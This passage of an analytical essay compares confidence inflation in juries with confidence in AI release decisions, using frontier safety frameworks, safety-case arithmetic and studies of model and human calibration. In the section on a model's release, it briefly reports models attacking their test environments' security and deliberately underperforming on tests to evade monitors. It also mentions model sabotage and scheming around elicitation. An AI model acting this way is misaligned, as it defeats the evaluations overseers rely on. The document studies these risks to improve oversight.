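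The four questions made a large difference. The maid won at most 49% of the special verdicts, because she needed favourable answers to all four questions and only 49% of people agreed that the employer had acted with malice or reckless disregard. Given the overall total, she must have won at least 72% of the other verdicts.

In the second experiment, 220 people in 49 juries listened to a longer version of the trial and deliberated over Zoom. Some juries gave an ordinary verdict, and others answered the four questions and gave reasons for their answers.

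| Procedure | Jurors against the maid before deliberation | Juries against the maid afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary verdict | 43% | 41% |
| Questions with reasons | 48% | 93% |

The contrast is smaller than it looks. Juries asked for an ordinary verdict had to reach a unanimous one within 30 minutes, whereas juries that answered the questions could decide by majority and so could not deadlock. The published percentages imply that 8 of the 22 ordinary-verdict juries failed to agree. Of the 14 that did, 9 (64%) found against the maid.

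Burd and colleagues think the questions may have disrupted people's habit of judging the case as a whole. They say jurors probably didn't realise what their answers meant for the outcome. If so, some of them may have ruled against the maid without intending to. The case was designed to be ambiguous, so it has no correct verdict and we can't tell whether the questions made juries more accurate. Jurors who answered the questions and gave reasons were more confident in their jury's verdict than jurors who gave an ordinary verdict.

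Reasons written after a verdict therefore seem to justify the decision more than they check it, at least for the people who write them. They are more useful to others, because an appeal court can read a Spanish jury's reasons and see whether the jury ignored the alibi, though it can't easily see whether the jury gave the alibi too little weight.

American criminal courts don't use special verdicts, because defendants have a right to a final decision by the jury. In mock criminal cases run by the legal scholar Avani Sood, jurors who answered questions before reaching a verdict were sometimes more lenient. But in a mercy-killing case, the questions helped a Christian defendant and not a Muslim one.

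### How many guilty people would go free?

Laudan thought the existing standard already frees far too many guilty people. He estimated that about 75% of the 15,000 acquittals in US trials for violent crime in 2008 went to guilty defendants. He based this partly on Scotland, where juries could acquit with a verdict of "not proven", and 71% of people acquitted of homicide in one period received that verdict. He also used Kalven and Zeisel's survey, in which judges saw only 5% of cases as clear acquittals. He concluded that a false conviction should count as less than twice as bad as a false acquittal, which would put the threshold below 67%.

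Dei Vecchi finds this hard to reconcile with Laudan's main objection. If confidence is no guide to the strength of the evidence, Laudan can't use the opinions of judges and Scottish jurors to show that the evidence against acquitted defendants was strong. He also can't say that the standard requires too much evidence if, as he claims, it doesn't specify any amount. To support the estimate, he would have needed to examine the evidence in the acquittals.

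The estimate also counts everyone who is probably guilty as guilty. Dei Vecchi imagines a perfectly rational community in which 85% of acquitted defendants had a probability of guilt between 60% and 89%. It would be wrong to call 85% of the acquittals mistakes, but he goes too far in suggesting that the only remaining complaint would be moral. If those probabilities averaged 75% and were well calibrated, about 64% of all the acquitted would be guilty. We can't do this calculation for real courts because they lack the necessary calibration.

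Confidence inflation makes Laudan's lower threshold riskier than he intended. Jurors whose confidence matched the square of the warranted odds would feel 67% sure when the warranted probability was only 59%.

A legal system can take confidence out of at least part of the decision by requiring something that anyone can verify. Amaya mentions corroboration rules, under which a court may not accept one piece of evidence without another to support it. If a required second witness is missing, a juror's certainty can't make up for it. But such a rule doesn't account for how strong the evidence is. Starting from even odds, two independent witnesses with likelihood ratios of 2 make guilt 80% probable, and a single forensic match with a ratio of 1,000 makes it 99.9% probable. A strict corroboration rule would allow a conviction based on the two witnesses but not one based on the match alone. When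 there are two witnesses, the jury must still decide whether to believe them, and a coherence shift can affect that decision as much as any other.

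## How do decisions to approve AI systems use confidence?

Frontier developers, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, also have to make decisions on conflicting evidence. One set of tests may suggest that a new model could help people carry out serious cyberattacks, while another suggests that its safeguards block most attempts to misuse it. Someone then has to decide whether the company may release the model. An approval threshold is the condition that an AI system must meet before a company may train it further, use it or release it. If the condition is that a reviewer feels sure enough, confidence inflation could make it easier to meet, as Simon describes for juries.

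### What the companies require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set out rules for deciding whether to approve AI systems. In outline, staff test what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, they write an argument about the remaining risk, and a person or group in the company accepts or rejects it. The table compares the three documents.

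| Developer | What the decision-makers judge | Who decides | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Company leaders, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | "Confident", with no percentage |
| Google DeepMind | Whether the remaining risk is "acceptable" | "The appropriate governance function" | No percentage |
| Anthropic | Whether the risk assessment is adequate, including its case that benefits justify the risks | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No percentage |

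OpenAI first runs automated tests of a model's dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. For each test, staff set an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score they treat as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, which can ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to make the model do harm. The group then uses the scores and "holistic judgment" of everything else it knows to decide whether the model has reached the dangerous level.

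If the model has reached that level, staff choose safeguards and decide how to measure each one and how well it has to work. They also write a report on the ways severe harm could still happen (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). The group can recommend release if it is "confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". Approval therefore depends on the reviewers' state of mind, much as a jury's verdict does when jurors must be "firmly convinced". Reviewers could honestly say they were confident whether they were 80% or 99% sure.

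Google DeepMind checks each model against a set of "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. A model that reaches one of these levels needs a safety case before it is released externally. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company admits that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

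Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also says the whole industry should make a "strong argument" that its models won't make various kinds of catastrophe significantly more likely. But it says it can't promise to meet that standard alone, and commits to it only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic's policy comes closest to setting a standard of proof where it discusses AI that can automate the work of top research teams. Such systems might manipulate the evidence about their own safety, so Anthropic calls for "very high evidentiary standards", but it doesn't say how high they should be.

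All three companies may also take their competitors into account. OpenAI, for example, may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI publicly says it has relaxed them. This changes how much risk the company accepts, not how sure its reviewers are. Two groups of reviewers could therefore hold the same well-founded belief about a model but reach different decisions because the market had changed.

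### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied its rules to a model called GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". A model at the Critical level can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. To start taking precautions, reviewers only had to be unable to rule out that Astra was this dangerous, even if they didn't believe it was.

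By 1 September, they had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level. OpenAI nevertheless announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that "we believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and the release followed two days later. In tests with prompts designed to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether, instead of solving them, the models would attack the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

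These are large improvements, but no calculation shows that 91.5% is enough to meet the standard of "sufficiently minimize". Reviewers had to judge how many of the remaining 8.5% of requests the other safeguards would stop, and how much harm could come from the requests that got through. A perfect record is weaker evidence when it comes from fewer tests. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 independent tests without misbehaving once.

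OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the framework did not yet define that standard. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter requirements that OpenAI introduced in August, when Astra was already in development. If a company writes a standard while developing a model, the standard could drift towards what the model can pass, as Scurich suggests jurors' thresholds drift towards the evidence. OpenAI tightened its requirements and paused some training for two weeks, which is evidence against such drift in this case. Still, outsiders could check for drift more easily if the company had fixed the standard before it built the model.

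Ruling out a danger also takes confidence. Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached a threshold for automating AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. If reviewers' confidence is inflated, they may rule out such a danger too early.

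### Outside checks and the law

Company frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, describes three state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time.

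None of these duties specifies how sure a company must be that a model is safe before releasing it. Publishing a framework lets outsiders see that the company's test is whether its reviewers are "confident", but it doesn't make that word more precise.

In Europe, developers can follow a Code of Practice under the EU AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law. Its topics include risk assessment, security, incident response and advice from outside experts. But the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach, and OpenAI used the framework's wording when it approved Astra.

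The Illinois law goes further and is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much an audit reveals about confidence depends on what the auditor examines. Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year, which covers whether it followed its own procedures but not whether its decisions were right. Such a review could confirm that the right people approved a release without assessing whether the evidence justified their confidence.

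Other outside reviews do look at the evidence. Anthropic requires one when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The reviewers publish any disagreements, but the company makes the decision. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic thinks it would be best if third parties decided which safety arguments are adequate and countries agreed on standards of evidence. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that, until then, developers' ideas of a good assessment may differ greatly.

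### The parts of a safety case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to put a number on confidence in part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The case's main claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The case is an "inability" argument, which is meant to show that a model can't do serious harm even without safeguards. Once a model is as capable as Astra, a developer needs a different argument, for instance that its safeguards will hold.

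They used a method called Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical systems in general. It has three stages:

1. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.
2. Reviewers look for "defeaters", meaning reasons to doubt a claim, the evidence for it or the step between them. The developer has to answer each one or change the system or the argument.
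3. The developer records any minor doubts that remain, and someone decides whether the risk from them is acceptable.

Barrett and colleagues focus on the claim that if a new kind of AI-enabled attack appears, the company will detect it and take its model offline within seven days. This rests on three smaller claims: that monitoring will detect the attack within one day, that staff will revise the safety case within five more, and that the company will take the model offline within another day. The argument also needs a "side-claim" that no time is lost between these steps.

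The evidence for the last step might be a successful shutdown drill, which needs its own side-claim that the drill resembles a real emergency. Evidence that staff might not follow the shutdown procedure under commercial pressure would be a defeater. Under Assurance 2.0, the claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported until the developer answers this objection, however confident anyone feels.

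The search for defeaters is also supposed to counteract bias. Barrett and colleagues compare the developer and its challengers to opposing lawyers in court, whose biases largely cancel out. But coherence shifts occur in jurors, who hear both sides. Likewise, even if a strong challenger raises an objection, the person who approves the release must still decide whether the developer has answered it, and a coherence shift could bias that decision.

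Assurance 2.0 also includes measures of how much the evidence adds to what reviewers already believed. One is the probability of the claim after seeing the evidence minus the probability before. If test results raise a reviewer's confidence that monitoring will work from 90% to 92%, they have added only 2 percentage points, whereas they would have added 42 if she had started at 50%. This measure is useful because a high final figure may mostly reflect the reviewer's original opinion. But Bloomfield and Rushby don't say how large the difference should be, so reviewers have to judge that too.

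### From the parts to the whole

Once each part has a probability, reviewers can combine them. Suppose that a safety case needs four supporting claims, that all four have to be true, and that they are independent. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each, her confidence in the whole should be

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81, or 81%.

A reader who finds each of the four claims convincing in turn and ends up 95% sure of the whole is therefore 14 points too confident. Her only mistake is forgetting that small doubts add up; she hasn't distorted any of the evidence.

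Assurance 2.0 also offers a more cautious rule, which adds up the doubts. Four doubts of 5% make 20%, so confidence in the whole is at least 80%. Barrett and colleagues say that both rules assume the claims are independent, but only multiplication needs that assumption. Adding the doubts gives a safe minimum however the claims are related, because any overlap between the doubts can only reduce the total. If one hidden mistake would make all four claims false, and nothing else could, confidence in the whole would be 95%. With four claims at 95%, confidence in the whole therefore lies between 80% and 95%, and it is near the bottom of that range if the claims are independent.

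The seven-day claim depends on seven probabilities, one for each of the three smaller claims given its evidence and one for each of the four side-claims. Barrett and colleagues gave the three smaller claims illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. Multiplying all seven probabilities gave about 20% for the whole claim. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the cautious rule gave no confidence. To reach 95% for the whole claim under either rule, a reviewer would have to be about 99.3% sure of every part, and this argument is only a fragment of a full safety case.

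Confidence inflation could cause a large error here. Suppose the evidence warrants 95% confidence in each of the seven parts, but a reviewer feels 99.3% sure of each. She will put the whole at 95%, when the evidence warrants only 0.95 to the seventh power, or 70%. An error of about 4 points in each part produces an error of 25 points in the whole. (The errors in the parts weren't so small in odds, since the odds at 99.3% are about seven times the odds at 95%.) Breaking an argument into parts helps reviewers remember that doubts add up, but it doesn't correct inflated confidence in the parts.

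A low result means that the argument hasn't established safety, but the system may still be safe. The calculation treats every supporting claim as necessary, but a company that takes eight days to shut a model down instead of seven may still prevent most of the harm. The system may also be safe for reasons the argument doesn't cover.

A developer can also make a more modest claim, for instance that the chance of a disaster is no more than 0.1%. The reviewer's confidence is then her probability that this claim is true. Say she is 90% sure of it, and thinks that the chance of disaster would be 5% if the argument were wrong. The overall chance is then

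(0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 5%) = 0.59%,

almost six times the figure in the claim. Most of the danger comes from the possibility that the argument is mistaken. If inflation raised her confidence from 90% to 99%, the same calculation would give about 0.15%, and three-quarters of the risk would disappear from view with no change to the system.

### A panel of language models

Safety engineers often ask experts for the probabilities for the parts, but experts disagree and other people can't easily reproduce their estimates. Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. They gave the copies roles such as economist or policy analyst and asked each for a probability. Then they showed all the copies a summary of the answers and asked again. They stopped when the answers were close together (a standard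 deviation below 10 percentage points) or after five rounds. The final average gave more weight to the copies whose answers had changed least.

They first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all about events after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters. This is encouraging, but good calibration doesn't show that the panel could tell which events would happen. A juror who always says "80%" is perfectly calibrated if 80% of the defendants are guilty, even if the juror can't tell which ones. The panel's forecasts were also less extreme than the humans', which can improve calibration without any extra insight.

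The panel then estimated how likely each of eight objections to the cyber safety case was to hold up. It put seven between 62% and 73%, including the objection that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. It gave only a 19% chance to the eighth, that a model would scheme to get around the additional training meant to reveal its abilities. When Barrett and colleagues ran the panel ten times, its estimates typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

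Barrett and colleagues count this consistency as a strength. It makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but 50 copies of one model probably share the same blind spots, so their answers could be consistent and still wrong. Showing the copies one another's answers makes agreement more likely without adding evidence about cyberattacks. Giving more weight to copies that keep their original answers rewards steadiness even when those answers are wrong. A panel of people and different models, tested on questions about safety, would be more convincing. Barrett and colleagues also suggest adding human experts.

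### Why the numbers are hard to defend

Some objections are about how the numbers combine. The three steps in the seven-day plan may share a budget and a team, so they may not be independent. If monitoring detects an attack late, the rest of the plan may fail too. Both rules also reduce confidence whenever a developer adds another uncertain claim, so a thorough safety case can score worse than a careless one that leaves its assumptions unstated.

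To compensate, Bloomfield and Rushby let reviewers raise a score by hand when an argument proceeds in small, well-justified steps. This may be fair to a thorough developer, but it also lets a reviewer who already favours release raise the score for that reason. Barrett and colleagues call such adjustments subjective and want reviewers to justify them or follow stricter rules.

Separate arguments could legitimately raise confidence. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of establishing that a system is safe, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96%. But if both rely on the same test results or the same team's judgement, the second adds less. More complex methods, such as Bayesian networks, can represent these dependencies, but reviewers then have to estimate how strong each one is.

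There is little evidence that any of these methods work. Barrett and colleagues cite a review by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, which found that supporters of numerical methods mostly illustrated them with examples instead of testing them, and that some methods gave implausible results. In separate interviews with 19 safety practitioners, 13 viewed such methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that the absolute figures mean little. They recommend using the figures to compare versions of an argument or to find its weakest parts, mainly for less critical systems.

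If a release decision depends on whether confidence is above 95%, a method that can only rank arguments can't settle it. Trying to calculate a figure can still improve a safety case, because it shows reviewers which doubts matter most. Barrett and colleagues recommend the method mainly for this reason.

### Test scores and reviewers' confidence

Companies could avoid some of these difficulties by basing the decision on a test score, with a limit set in advance. Suppose a developer decides before testing that it won't release any model that completes more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. If a model completes 35%, the developer can't release it, even if coherence shifts have made every reviewer certain that it is safe. The 20% limit may be a bad choice, but the developer couldn't have adjusted it to suit the result.

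If a rule lets reviewers approve a release when they feel confident, inflated confidence can directly lead to approval. OpenAI's final test for safeguards is a rule of this kind. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's rules don't explicitly require confidence, but someone still has to become convinced that the risk is acceptable or that the assessment is adequate.

The companies do set some scores in advance, but these mostly trigger further review. At OpenAI, a score above the indicative threshold is only one part of a holistic judgement. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to warn it before a model reaches a critical level. If a model triggers an alert but reviewers decide that it is still far from that level and poses an acceptable risk, they may change the alert threshold. This could be a sensible correction if the threshold was too easily triggered, but it makes the threshold depend on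 the reviewers' confidence.

In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests and decided to require an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from a dangerous level. It reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often. These are good reasons, since a fixed test of the wrong thing offers little protection. But the change gave more weight to judgement, which left more room for confidence inflation.

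A numerical threshold still requires judgement if people have to interpret the number. One of Anthropic's current thresholds is a doubling in the rate of AI progress. In its example, more computing power and better methods together normally give a ninefold improvement in a year, so doubling the rate would give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). To apply the threshold, Anthropic also has to judge how much progress to expect without help from AI, and whether AI research tools plausibly caused a substantial part of the increase. It says that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

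Even a simple test score means little unless the test was adequate. Astra scored 100% on a test of its ability to exploit known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from more recent flaws. Low scores can also mislead. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being caught. OpenAI's framework treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a minimum, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

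A simple example shows how much a reviewer's judgement about a test can matter. Before testing, a model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. If the test is adequate, a harmless model gets a low score 95% of the time and a dangerous one only 5% of the time. If the test is inadequate, both kinds get a low score 95% of the time. The table gives the probability that a model with a low score is harmless, depending on how likely the reviewer thinks it is that the test was adequate.

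| Probability that the test was adequate | Probability that the model is harmless |
|---|---|
| 60% | 70% |
| 90% | 87% |
| 99% | 94% |

The score is the same in every row. Just as a juror who leans towards guilt may overrate the police investigation, a reviewer who leans towards release may trust the test more after seeing a low score. She could then move from the first row to the last without seeing any new results.

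## Do people who assess AI safety evidence become too confident?

A limited search found no experiment that measured coherence shifts or calibration in people who approve AI systems, so all the evidence here is indirect. The closest studies involve people checking an AI's answers, students arguing one side of a legal case, AI models stating how sure they are, and researchers comparing proposals for safety research. Nobody in these studies had to decide whether a system was safe enough to release.

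### People checking an AI's answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment, reported in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and an invented language called Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants said how probable each answer was at the start, after reading an answer and explanation from OpenAI's GPT-4, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. They knew that GPT-4 was usually, but not always, right. It answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half of the participants also received AI-written questions to guide their research, but these didn't make them more accurate.

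The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. For participants without the list, the published averages imply that the odds they gave GPT-4's answer rose about sevenfold from start to finish when it was right and about 3.5-fold when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% would end at 88% on the right answers and 78% on the wrong ones. Their average confidence would be about 85%, while 75% of the answers were right. The real figure is probably somewhat lower, because confidence ratings near 0% or 100% have a large effect on average odds.

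If people weigh evidence correctly, research should on average make them less confident in a wrong answer, but these participants became more confident. They may have trusted GPT-4 too little at first and then caught up, but Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants grew surer of a whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it. In one question, both possible Lojban translations began with the same words for "At the funeral, I", and GPT-4 explained these words before choosing between the two. Confirming that explanation gave participants no evidence about which translation was right, since the likelihood ratio was 1. Someone reviewing a safety case could make the same mistake by confirming that the tests ran as described and then feeling surer that they were the right tests.

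The last 39 participants also became more confident in wrong answers, even though they could earn $15 for each correct answer. Participants without the list got 74% of the questions right, about what they would have scored by always agreeing with GPT-4. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and got 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored very low. Seeing an answer first may therefore have pulled people towards GPT-4's level of accuracy, though ten people are too few to be sure.

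Recchia and colleagues think that something similar could happen when people judge whether a powerful model is safe. Reviewers usually know the developer's conclusion, and the model's competence at other tasks may make them more likely to trust it. But reviewers at AI companies are experts who can spend weeks on a decision, while these participants were mostly answering questions outside their field.

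### People assessing their own side's case

Barrett and colleagues regard blind spots as inevitable when developers assess their own systems. The best evidence on how taking a side affects judgement comes from law. Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, asked 149 students in Bonn to imagine being interns for either the prosecution or the defence in the theft case against Hans. The students read the evidence and spent 20 minutes outlining an argument for their side. They then predicted how a real court would decide the case, and earned an extra €5 if they were right.

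By then the students had no reason to favour their side. Yet 64% of the prosecution interns predicted a conviction, compared with 50% of the defence interns. On average, the prosecution interns put the probability of guilt at 66%, and the defence interns put it at 50%. Three of the four Oldenburg judges who had considered the same file would have convicted, so the prosecution interns were right more often. Taking a side can therefore improve a prediction when that side is correct.

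In a second experiment, 92 students could win €100 for a correct prediction, though only one in ten actually played for the money. They took longer to decide, but the gap was still 16 percentage points. Each experiment alone gives fairly weak evidence, and the second result is not significant at the usual cut-off even on a one-sided test. Pooling the two gives a gap of about 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 27, so the effect is probably real but might be small.

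The students also rated the evidence before and after, on a scale from −500 to 500. In the first experiment, the prosecution interns marked down the exculpatory evidence by 125 points, and the defence interns marked down the incriminating evidence by 55. Both groups changed their ratings of the evidence for their own side much less. Statistically, these shifts accounted for the whole effect of the role, and the choice of which documents to reread accounted for none of it. But the students gave their second ratings after making their predictions, so they may have adjusted the ratings to fit.

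A third experiment tested whether people could set the bias aside when it would hurt their own side. Twenty-nine students made plea-bargain offers for a fine of between 0 and 100 days' income. The instructions explained that predicting the verdict accurately would serve their side best. The prosecution interns asked for 70 days on average, and the defence interns offered 18. Half of the defence interns offered nothing, meaning they preferred to go to court. The gap remained significant without the students who refused to bargain, though that left only 19 people.

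Engel and Glöckner also describe an experiment by Simon and colleagues that is closer to a developer's internal review. Participants investigated a case of cheating at a university, on behalf of either the university or the student, and were told to be fair and objective. The side they worked for still shifted their verdicts by 17 percentage points, and they came to hope that it would win. In a follow-up, those who most wanted their side to win showed the most bias.

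A safety team that writes the case for releasing a model is in a similar position. Its members have spent far longer than 20 minutes building the argument, and they may own shares in the company. But they also know far more about the subject than the students did, and some are employed to find dangers, which could bias them in the other direction. These experiments are a good reason to have someone other than the author of a safety case decide whether it succeeds, though we can't infer from them how large the bias would be among engineers.

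Two findings suggest remedies. In the first experiment, the half of the students who took longer to make their prediction showed no detectable bias. Taking longer may have helped them, or less biased people may find such decisions harder. Engel and Glöckner also cite evidence that coherence shifts fade with time, which would favour waiting a few days between finishing a safety case and ruling on it.

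### When AI models do the reviewing

If human reviewers are biased, developers might use AI models instead, as Barrett and colleagues did with their panel of language models. Modern models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but longer reasoning might make them more confident without making them more accurate.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on five sets of exam-style questions. The models often said they were more than 85% confident in answers that were wrong, and deeper reasoning made them even more overconfident. The researchers then had a model look for flaws in the first chain of reasoning. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a second look by a model is not a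 dependable safeguard.

Judging the strength of evidence is closer to a safety reviewer's job. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 300 sentences from the reports of the UN's climate panel. The scientists who wrote the reports had labelled each sentence with low, medium, high or very high confidence, and the model had to work out the label. Lacombe and colleagues varied how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model could use for thinking.

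| Thinking budget | Labels the model got right |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| 64 to 192 tokens (best result) | 45.0% |
| 768 tokens (worst result) | 35.7% |
| 24,576 tokens (maximum) | 41.7% |

A little thinking helped the model, but the maximum amount did no better than none. The model also overrated the science more as its thinking budget grew. On average, its labels were 6% too confident without thinking and 21.3% too confident with a budget of 384 tokens. In a similar task about which substances cause cancer, its overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% while accuracy fell. This isn't a coherence shift, because the model had no side to favour. But a safety reviewer who overrated the evidence by this much would approve too many systems.

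Letting the model search the web raised its accuracy to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than time spent thinking. That is plausible, but the climate reports are online with their labels, so the model may sometimes have just found the correct label.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes something more like a coherence shift in the written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. With more time to think, the model recalled or invented details that supported its first guess, grew more confident, and then gave a wrong answer to a question it had been unsure about. In a constraint satisfaction network, a conclusion strengthens the evidence for it in much the same way. Unlike jurors, who reinterpret testimony they have heard, this model made up some of its evidence.

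One newer study is too inconsistent to add much. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that long reasoning can make models overconfident. They gave 47 trick questions to a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and measured the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy. The gap shrank from 0.104 to 0.050 and then 0.015 as the model reasoned for longer, which contradicts their argument. They also report that the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 25 percentage points throughout, which is impossible if the other figures are right.

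Debate is another way to use models as reviewers. One model argues that a system is safe, another argues that it isn't, and a judge decides. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates on policy questions between ten models. After each of three rounds, each model privately stated its chance of winning. The average rose from 72.9% to 83.3%. Exactly one side wins a debate, so the two probabilities should add up to 100% and average 50%. By the end, the models were about 33 points too confident on average. As with the mock jurors who split evenly over a verdict, we can detect this overconfidence without knowing which side deserved to win.

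When models debated copies of themselves and knew they had exactly a 50% chance of winning, their average confidence began at 50% but still rose to 57.1%. Reminding reviewers how often claims like the one under review turn out to be true may therefore help, though it doesn't fully prevent the rise in confidence. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, putting their chance of winning at 65% on average, so people have this problem too.

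These debaters were defending an assigned side, like the interns in Bonn, so a model that only judges the debate might be less overconfident. All these models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the results show that overconfidence can grow with reasoning or debate, but not that it still does in the models a developer would use today.

### Can experts and models judge safety research?

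*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had a clear preference and reported strong confidence in it.

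Other researchers' scores matched these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the other models weren't clearly better than guessing. With little reasoning, Fable 5 scored only 48%, so longer reasoning seems to have made a newer model more accurate here. But with 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

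Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. When both proposals answered the same research question, models gave too much weight to how closely each one answered it, despite a warning in their instructions. A model reviewing a safety case might similarly rate an argument too highly because it covers every item on a checklist.

The results for the human researchers are more relevant to confidence. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of two others who had scored the same proposals without discussing them with that researcher.

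| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Guessing would produce agreement about 50% of the time. Before the discussions, even the strongly confident researchers agreed with others only slightly more often than that (59%). Afterwards they agreed 68% of the time, which is clearly above chance, so strong confidence was somewhat informative. But the 68% is based on only 65 comparisons, and the rise from 59% could be due to chance.

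Talking to a colleague didn't seem to make the researchers more confident, although discussion tends to do so in other settings. They reported strong confidence in 76 of 370 comparisons before the discussions and in 65 of 353 afterwards. In 17% of disagreements, one of the researchers had misread the proposal, a mistake that a colleague could point out. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work on future AIs, which discussion is less likely to resolve.

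The researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. A reader commenting on the online announcement of *TASTE* objected that this is too little for a considered opinion, and a real safety review would take far longer. *TASTE* also measures agreement between experts, who can all be wrong, and nobody carried out the proposed research to see which projects succeeded. Still, *TASTE* suggests that a single expert's confidence is a poor basis for a decision about AI safety until somebody has compared it with the opinions of others.

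### When the argument may be flawed

Inflated confidence can do more damage when the harm is rare but severe. As the earlier example of a 0.1% risk showed, most of the danger may lie in the possibility that the safety argument is mistaken. Suppose an argument puts the risk of a disaster at 1 in 10,000. There is a 2% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 5%. The overall risk is

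(0.98 × 0.0001) + (0.02 × 0.05) = 0.0011,

or about 11 in 10,000. That is 11 times the risk stated in the argument.

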